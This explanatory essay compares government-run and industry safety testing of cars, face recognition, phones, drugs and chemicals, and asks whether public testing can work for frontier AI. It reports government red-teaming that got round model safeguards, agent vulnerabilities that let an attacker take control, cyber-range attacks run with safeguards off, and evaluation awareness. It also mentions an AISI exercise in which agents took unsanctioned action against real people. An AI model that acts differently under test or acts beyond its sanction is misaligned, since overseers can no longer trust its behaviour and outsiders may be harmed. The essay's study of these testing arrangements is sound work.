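# Government-run testing versus industry studies in disputes over technological harm, and whether it can work for frontier AI

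## What these disputes are about and who does the testing

The US government crashes new cars into barriers and publishes the results, while the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely test those systems themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the car tests and gives each car it tests a rating of one to five stars. The Associated Press drew the same comparison in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) and described the tech industry as "largely entrusted to police itself".

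The difference matters most when people disagree about whether a product is dangerous. One side makes a harm claim, which says that the product causes, or could cause, a specified injury to people, property or other systems. The claim might be that a phone's radio waves harm the person holding it, or that an AI model helps amateurs break into computer networks. The maker replies that the product is safe. A regulator that has to decide can rely on the maker's studies, have someone else test the product, or test it itself.

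### Four questions inside one dispute

People on both sides tend to argue about "safety" as though it were a single measurement. A harm claim raises at least four questions, and a good test of one can leave the rest untouched:

- What does the product do?
- How much of it do people meet in use?
- What injury follows?
- How much injury is acceptable?

In NHTSA's frontal crash test, for example, the agency belts two dummies into a car, one the size of an average man and one the size of a small woman, and runs the car into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. Instruments record the force on each dummy's head, neck, chest, pelvis, legs and feet, which shows what the car does in this particular crash. NHTSA then converts the forces into a chance of serious injury, meaning one that puts a person in hospital. A car earns five stars if that chance is below 10% and one star if it is above 40%.

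NHTSA runs frontal, side and rollover tests because those types make up the majority of crashes on American roads. When it combines the results into an overall score, it weights them by the share of real-world injuries that each type causes. Hitting the barrier in the frontal test is equivalent to a head-on collision with a similar car travelling at the same speed, so a small car's five-star rating does not show how well it would protect people in a collision with a heavy SUV. NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other.

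Crash tests cannot determine how much injury is acceptable. The overall score ranks cars by comparing each with the fleet average, but it doesn't set a level at which a car is too dangerous to sell. The ranking also depends on a judgement about which injuries to count. In side-crash tests, for instance, NHTSA measures the force on the lower spine but leaves it out of the star rating, and reports it separately if it is excessive.

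Disputes about AI have the same four parts, but there is much less evidence about exposure and injury. To test a claim that a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon, a tester can ask the model chemistry questions and mark the answers. The marks don't show how many people with bad intentions would ask, or whether they could follow the instructions in a real laboratory, let alone how much of that risk a society should tolerate for the sake of the model's legitimate uses. NHTSA can consult records of real injuries, whereas many claims about AI concern injuries that have not happened yet. Partly for this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, advised policymakers to look beyond observed harms to simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to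 make a system misbehave.

### What testing an AI model involves

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer produces the weights through training, in which computers adjust them repeatedly using enormous quantities of data. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do.

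Bommasani and colleagues use the term "foundation model" for a model that can power many different applications, and "frontier model" for the most capable of these. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI models". Which models count as frontier changes quickly. The California report's examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Many frontier models now also work as agents, using software tools and carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister for AI described agents that work on a task for hours or days with little or no further instruction (Narayan, 2026).

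A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. One common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a tester can score many models in the same way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The company Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing centre. DualChem measures "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. It also measures whether the model's safeguards hold, which is a separate matter because a model may be able to explain something dangerous and still refuse to.

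AI testers need more secrecy than crash testers do. NHTSA publishes its test procedures, and knowing the speed of the barrier test in advance does not by itself make a car stronger. But a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why the company kept DualChem's data out of circulation. A test whose questions are hidden from developers is called a held-out test.

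Evaluating an AI agent is harder than grading an answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was right. A tester who doesn't read through all the steps can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Testers also differ in how much of a system they can inspect. With black-box access, a tester can only give the system inputs and read its outputs, often through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the source code or, for an AI model, its weights and its internal activity as it produces an answer. Many arrangements fall in between. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows officials to request access ranging from an API connection to source code.

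### Who can do the testing

An industry study is a test or study that the maker, or someone else with a commercial stake in the result, runs or pays for. A private evaluator is a non-government organisation, separate from the developer, that tests the developer's products or examines its practices. In a government-run test, a public body controls the design, conduct and reporting, even if it pays a contractor to carry out the work.

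Three public bodies matter most for frontier AI, and only the European one has legal power over developers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded by the government in 2023 and now part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading models before and after their release. It has no power to require these tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation.

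In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, evaluates AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It does this under voluntary agreements with developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

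The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office first used its legal powers on 29 August, when it sent developers binding requests for information.

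Real systems mix these arrangements. In the United States, car manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, which cover everything from windshield wipers to fuel leaks. NHTSA also crash-tests some models and gives them star ratings, which go beyond the legal minimum. For model year 2025, the agency chose 37 vehicles to test. Together with earlier results for unchanged models, these tests provided ratings for about 87% of the new fleet, leaving the rest with only the manufacturer's certification.

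In chemical regulation, a company may produce the safety study, but the regulator decides much of how it does so. Henry and Conrad (2007), in *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, explain the US rules from the industry's side; both worked for the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical makers. Under the Good Laboratory Practice rules, a company that submits a study to the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration must follow a written protocol that the agency has approved, use written procedures for collecting data, and keep a full record so that others can review the work later. This is still an industry study, but the company has less control over it than if it chose its own method and announced the result.

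DualChem is also a hybrid. A private firm developed the questions with a government partner and tested about 30 models on them, and the government can now use the test for its own purposes. The EU AI Act allows another kind of hybrid, in which the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the Commission controls how they design, run and report the evaluation, it counts as a government-run test, whoever employs the experts.

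### What "independent" can mean

Almost everyone in these disputes says they want independent testing, but the term is ambiguous because a test involves several jobs: designing it, paying for it, conducting it, interpreting the numbers, and deciding what to publish. People may call a test independent when the technology's maker has stayed out of only one of these.

Manufacturers have almost no role in NHTSA's star ratings. The agency writes the procedures, chooses the cars, assigns the stars and publishes the test reports. In an explanation posted by 2004, NHTSA said that it buys its test cars from dealerships around the country, as any customer would, and called it a common misperception that manufacturers supply them. If manufacturers chose the cars, they could pick unusually good ones.

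Private AI evaluators are usually only partly independent of the companies whose models they test. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes its own findings. It also gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Such an evaluator can draw its own conclusions while depending on developers for the access and computing it needs to reach them. The Associated Press noted that the big AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

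A test can be independent of the company and still lack any check on the government body that runs it. In 2026 a US executive order set up a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, includes the objection that nobody outside would be able to catch mistakes. Liu wanted federally funded research centres to act as assessors because they take no money from the developers whose models they would judge.

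Henry and Conrad distinguish conflicts of interest from bias, which is useful even to readers who distrust the chemical industry. A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could impair someone's objectivity, such as shares in the company under review. Bias is partiality that comes from a person's views, training or affiliations. Institutions can often exclude people with conflicts of interest but can only ask for biases to be disclosed, since every scientist has some. A tester with no money at stake may still have strong opinions about AI.

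### Where the positions part

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, raised the basic question with the Associated Press: if the largest AI companies run their own evaluations and also hire outside evaluators, "what role does government testing actually play"? People's answers depend largely on five questions.

These disputes are partly about who pays for a test and whether the funding changes the result. Henry and Conrad argue that regulators should judge a study by its methods, regardless of why it was done. Critics of industry studies think funding influences choices that no rule on methods can control.

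Another question is whether a product behaves the same in tests as it does in use. Software can respond to signs that a test is under way, which a car with no software could not do in a crash test. For AI models, the concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and, possibly, to act differently because of it.

People also disagree about how much of the product testers need to see. Some think black-box access is enough for most purposes. Others favour white-box access or embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work within an AI company with access like that of its employees.

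These disputes also concern the harm threshold, the measured level above which a product counts as harmful or requires an extra safeguard, and who should set it. AI companies currently apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.

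The last question is whether governments are able to test frontier models well. To do so, a public body needs skilled staff, a lot of computing power, and enough independence from both the industry and the politicians who oversee it to report a result that neither likes.

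## The case for governments running their own tests

Supporters of government-run testing argue that a public body has no sales to protect, can run the same test on every maker's product, can use secret material, and is accountable to the public. Government tests of face recognition, phones and frontier AI support much of this argument, although governments have interests of their own.

### What supporters say

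Some supporters care most about accountability. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that letting AI labs police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm. He added that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in government could make policy that serves the public. Toh also criticized the US government. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, which left the public little basis for judging its work.

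Others want governments to understand AI for themselves. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from DSIT, the UK's technology department, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI was building scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems as they evolve, "not after the fact". A government with its own testers doesn't have to wait for a company to explain what a new model can do. At least one large developer agrees that this is useful. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked US policymakers to give the American testing centre more money and support.

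A public tester is also well placed to compare companies. A developer can run a published benchmark on a competitor's model, but the competitor is unlikely to share an unreleased version with its safeguards switched off. Governments can sometimes get that access. They can also test models from countries whose developers don't cooperate with them, if the weights are public. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The same month, AISI and CAISI reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in a joint test.

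The most ambitious American proposal was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide the model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* pointed out that the existing American arrangements were a patchwork of voluntary commitments and agency guidance.

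The senators wanted classified testing in which government testers would attack the systems as skilfully as sophisticated malicious attackers. The Energy Department runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has staff and buildings cleared for secret work. But secrecy is hard to reconcile with the public explanation that Toh asked for. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to report to Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system based on the test results, and it would then update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

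The bill requires developers to take the test but sets no pass mark, so doing badly would not break the law. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government to collect evidence first and let Congress decide later what to require. They asked the department to study options ranging from certification and licensing to nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

Congress has shown little sign of taking up the bill. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

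### Face recognition: one test for 99 developers

A government laboratory has already intervened in a dispute between outside researchers and companies over face recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and another colleague reported similar gaps in Amazon's software in January 2019, Amazon objected that they had tested the wrong task, because guessing someone's sex is different from recognising who they are.

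NIST, the US standards institute, accepted the distinction and then measured what the earlier studies had not. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, explain that a recognition program converts each face into a set of numbers, compares two sets to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The program can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

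Developers sent NIST their software without readable source code, and NIST staff ran it on photographs that the developers had not seen. In AI terms, this was a held-out test with black-box access. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. A university would struggle to assemble a comparable collection, because the government obtained these photographs when people were arrested or sought to travel or immigrate.

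False positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between demographic groups, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged.

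NIST also found exceptions. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the general pattern. Some very accurate programs for searching large databases had no detectable gap in false positives. So the researchers who warned about bias were right that it was widespread, but the technology did not make it inevitable, and a careful buyer could avoid much of it. Establishing this required testing nearly the whole industry on the same photographs, which a study of three products could not do.

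Besides being large, NIST's test had the advantage of measuring both false positives and false negatives at thresholds typical of real use. Most organisations that use face recognition set one threshold for everyone. Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies that instead held the false positive rate constant, because this method hides differences in false positives. Anyone could in principle have used NIST's method, so this advantage is an argument for good method as much as for government testing.

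The result didn't end the dispute. The Los Angeles Times (2019) thought it unlikely to reconcile critics and defenders of the technology, since NIST had described earlier research as incomplete while confirming similar trends. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to American police and had argued more publicly with the researchers than any other company, didn't take part, although Microsoft and the Chinese companies SenseTime, Hikvision and Tencent did (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*). Craig Watson of NIST said that Amazon's cloud-based software didn't work with NIST's procedures and that the institute was discussing future tests with the company.

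NIST needed software it could run itself, but a cloud service runs on the seller's computers. Many frontier AI models reach users the same way, so a government that wants to test them privately needs either a copy of the model or some assurance about what the developer can see during the tests. Participation was also voluntary, so NIST could not make Amazon submit anything.

NIST's results are little evidence of how often people come to harm. Some of the algorithms were prototypes that nobody could yet buy. More importantly, the consequences of an error depend on what the software is used for. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again, but a false match in a search for passport fraud could lead to a false accusation. In some police investigations the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the photograph. Differences in false positive rates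 then don't matter, and the outcome depends on how well the officers judge the candidates. Grother and colleagues therefore advised organisations to test the specific software they use on their own images.

### Testing the software the police actually use

The UK was late to follow this advice. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test the program police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The results are in NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

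NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It placed one picture of each in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and the three main ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, and the program ranked the right photograph first in 3,510. It also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false.

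At a threshold of 0.8, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a stricter threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program then found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the database.

A false match may put people already in the database on a list of candidates for a crime they had nothing to do with. It doesn't directly harm the person in the photograph that the police are trying to identify. Officers then check the list, but NPL did not test how well they do so. Like NIST's study, NPL's test measured the software's performance, not how many people the police wrongly investigated.

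NPL's test was valuable because it covered the version the police were using, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. The company had released that version in 2020 and updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. If NPL had tested the latest product instead, the results might have been better, but the police might have learned nothing about their own searches. The Home Office said that it had since tested and bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

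But this case also weakens the claim that governments have nothing to protect. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents also seen by the Guardian, reports that the bias had been known for over a year before the Home Office admitted it. Police forces had complained that a measure addressing the bias gave them fewer potential suspects, and they successfully argued for its reversal. No one had told the data protection regulator, the ICO, about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

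The Home Office wasn't selling the software, but police forces wanted to keep using it in a particular way. NPL's measurements still appear sound, and they were damaging to the body that paid for them. The problem was what officials did with the results before the public saw them. Government-run testing needs some protection against this, such as a duty to publish or to inform another regulator, especially when the government is a customer.

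### Phones: a limit and a method already existed

Government tests of phone radiation have settled disputes much faster. Phones give off radio waves, and the body absorbs some of the energy as heat. Regulators limit the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. In the United States the limit for the head and trunk is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue.

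In August 2019 the Chicago Tribune published the results of tests it had paid an accredited laboratory to run. Several popular phones, including the iPhone 7, exceeded the limit for radiofrequency exposure. Apple replied that the laboratory had not set up the phones properly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, then tested the models in its own laboratory, using both phones bought from shops and phones supplied by the makers. In December it reported that all of them complied.

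The second case went against the company. France's radio regulator, the Agence nationale des fréquences (ANFR), routinely takes phones off the market for testing. In September 2023 it ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12, which had been on sale for almost three years. ANFR had measured 5.74 watts per kilogram in a test simulating a phone held in the hand or carried in a trouser pocket, above the European limit of 4 for limbs. The phone had passed a separate test for the head and trunk, which uses a different limit. Apple disputed the finding and blamed the French test protocol, but it wrote a software update for phones in France. ANFR measured an updated phone at 3.94 watts per kilogram and allowed sales to continue.

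Both cases took months or less because the hard arguments had already been settled. The law contained a harm threshold, and engineers had agreed how to measure a phone against it, including what liquid to use in place of human tissue, where to place the phone, and how to average the result. The regulators only had to answer the first of the four questions, what the product does. The iPhone 12 first tested above the limit and later below it, and ANFR didn't have to prove that the phone had hurt anyone or get Apple to accept that it could.

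The same arrangement limits what such a test can settle. Someone who thinks that 1.6 watts per kilogram is too high, or that every phone should be tested directly against the body, has no reason to change their mind when the FCC finds that phones comply. The FCC's retest answered the Tribune's claim that phones violated the rules, but it did not address the wider claim that compliant phones are harmful. Face recognition had no comparable legal limit on differences between groups, so NIST could report a hundredfold difference, but regulators had nothing to enforce.

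### What government tests of frontier AI have found

AI is closer to face recognition in this respect. Governments have built serious tests but have few agreed limits to compare the results with.

Some of the tests examine safeguards. AISI employs people who try to get past a model's protections, and by December 2025 they had succeeded with every system they tested, according to DSIT. The protections did improve between model generations, as the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours.

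American testers have found flaws in a finished product too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI had tested the product itself before release, so this is good evidence that outside specialists can find problems a developer misses, though it doesn't prove that they have to work for a government.

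The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more results on hacking than on any other subject. It has tracked AI systems' hacking ability since 2023, first by asking chatbots simple questions and then by setting self-contained hacking puzzles. It now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that mimic real systems. An agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and has to sustain an attack over many steps, which separate puzzles cannot test.

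One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

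The results changed within weeks as newer models were tested and testing continued. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the OpenAI model also completed The Last Ones, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives new results for Mythos Preview. In December, AISI reported on its hardest range so far, Zero Energy.

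| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later round) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later round) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
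| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between two completions and three could easily be luck, so it doesn't justify ranking Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the difference between completing none of the attempts and completing all of them.

AISI's testing has also created risks. In a 2026 exercise covering seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI disclosed and investigated the incident, and changed its security. A government that tests dangerous abilities has to contain them, just as a developer does.

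### The December 2026 result

Zero Energy represents a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The NCSC's review is an example of the in-house security expertise that supporters say a government can draw on. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one contained no deliberately planted weakness. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

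AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The only incomplete run, by GPT-6 Astra, ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

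AISI meant the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break in, but a mistake in the network's set-up let them reach some of those systems from the beginning, though without login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models had started from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside, but much better evidence about what they could do once inside. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, which suggests that the head start wasn't enough. AISI plans to test each starting position separately in the next version.

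Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that made the attack easier than many real ones would be. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching, and no person or other AI system responded to the attack. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation.

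Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than a real company in some ways, because it had no careless users or old, neglected machines. AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results, so it treats the results as a minimum. These differences don't cancel out neatly, so nobody can use the 12 successes in 12 runs to calculate a success rate against real companies.

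### From a simulated network to real harm

The first question in a harm claim is what the product does, and AISI's result answers it unusually well. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra can repeatedly and cheaply take over a small, well-secured network, starting from inside it. A company would now find this hard to dispute.

It is less clear how exposed the public is. The public uses versions with safeguards and monitoring, and AISI said that an attacker would still need to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any defenders. These barriers vary in strength, and AISI has itself got round safeguards. They may also be temporary. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, and users can remove the safeguards from such models.

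AISI's test didn't measure harm, such as money stolen, services interrupted or people hurt. It also didn't measure how much the models would add to what human attackers can already do. AISI has nothing like NHTSA's injury records to link a score on a cyber range to real-world damage.

Haigh sensibly limited his conclusions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this expert judgement on both AISI's test and what the NCSC commonly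 sees in those networks.

AISI also had no dispute with OpenAI to resolve, because its findings supported the company's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. Zero Energy is therefore a weaker test of government as a referee than the phone cases were. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI released it later that month, and AISI published its results on 1 December. ANFR could take the iPhone 12 off the market because it had measured the phone above a legal limit. No such limit applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI had no power to enforce one, so the government's main public response was to advise potential victims to improve their defences.

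## The case for relying on developers' own tests under public rules

OpenAI, not AISI, decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was ready for release. Companies normally test their own products, even in strictly regulated industries. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, pesticide makers commission the studies of their own pesticides, and American carmakers certify their own cars. Defenders of this arrangement don't have to believe that companies are honest, because they want the state to write the testing rules, check the work and punish cheating while the maker runs the tests.

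### Why the maker might be the best tester

The maker usually knows its product best. An AI developer has the training data, the weights and every intermediate version of a model, so it can look for problems before it has a finished model to send to anyone else. It can also act on what it finds. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

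The company that hopes to profit from a product also pays for the tests, and injured people can sue it if it wrongly judges the product safe. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a good reason to look for dangers early. It is a weaker deterrent against the worst AI risks, because the damage could exceed anything a company could pay, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

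A government that tested everything would be slow. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a single test of one kind of ability. Governments also get blamed for products they approve. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in 1999, so senators questioned the agency as well as the company. Officials who fear that kind of criticism may keep asking for more evidence while people who would benefit from a product wait.

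Henry and Conrad go further and argue that studies done for regulators are often more reliable than university research. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to base an important decision on a company's paper, the company has to supply the data and methods behind it. University laboratories rarely work under such strict record-keeping rules. This is a fair point, but it applies only to industries that have such rules.

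### Drugs: the company runs the trial, but the FDA can say no

A drug company first tests a drug on cells and animals. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for the first human trial, then waits 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. Early trials usually involve a small number of people and mainly test safety and dosage. Later trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

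When the company applies for approval, it submits data on individual patients as well as averages. FDA statisticians can then rerun the analysis and check, for example, whether the result depends on how the company counted people who dropped out. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the submitted data with the original medical records. The FDA then approves the drug or explains why it won't. The company cannot legally sell the drug without this approval.

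The inspections do catch fraud, but they protect the public only if the findings reach the people making the decision. In 2002 FDA inspectors visited the clinic that had enrolled the most patients, over 400, in a large trial of the antibiotic Ketek. They found serious problems with its data, and the doctor in charge later went to prison for fraud. But the FDA didn't tell the advisory committee about the problems before it voted on the drug in January 2003.

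Companies can also influence which tests count. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) examines a change to the cancer tests that drugs must pass. Companies used to test a drug on rats and ordinary mice for 18 to 24 months. In 1997 an international body of regulators and industry scientists agreed that a six-month test on genetically engineered mice could replace the long mouse study, although nobody had yet shown that the new test reliably detected carcinogens.

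Industry then paid for most of the work to find out. All nine members of the project's steering committee came from industry. Of the 21 substances the project tested on the new mice, 15 do not cause cancer in humans and six do. This selection was good for measuring how often the test raises false alarms, which cost companies money, but poor for measuring how often it misses a real carcinogen. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have picked different substances but accepted the choice. The FDA had earlier refused to let companies drop the second species altogether, and regulators took more control once the new test's weaknesses became obvious, but the power to refuse a drug is worth less if the industry designs the test.

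### Chemicals: what good laboratory practice checks

Pesticide and chemical companies often hire contract laboratories for safety studies. In the 1970s, one of the largest in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago. In 1976, an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of one of IBT's rat studies. Investigators who visited the laboratory found that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with new ones without disclosing it in the reports. The EPA later rejected most of the IBT pesticide studies it reviewed, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

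IBT wasn't the only laboratory with bad records, but the scandal made regulation hard to oppose. The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1978, and the EPA followed in 1983. Besides the written protocol and procedures, the rules require a quality-assurance unit whose members don't work on the study they check. The laboratory has to keep preserved specimens and raw data, including records of animal deaths, and government inspectors can examine them.

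These rules deal with the kind of fraud IBT committed. According to Henry and Conrad, they give reviewers good reason to believe that the experimenters followed the protocol and accurately reported measurements they had actually taken. Even these industry authors accept that the rules can't guarantee that another laboratory would get the same result, or that anyone will interpret the result correctly.

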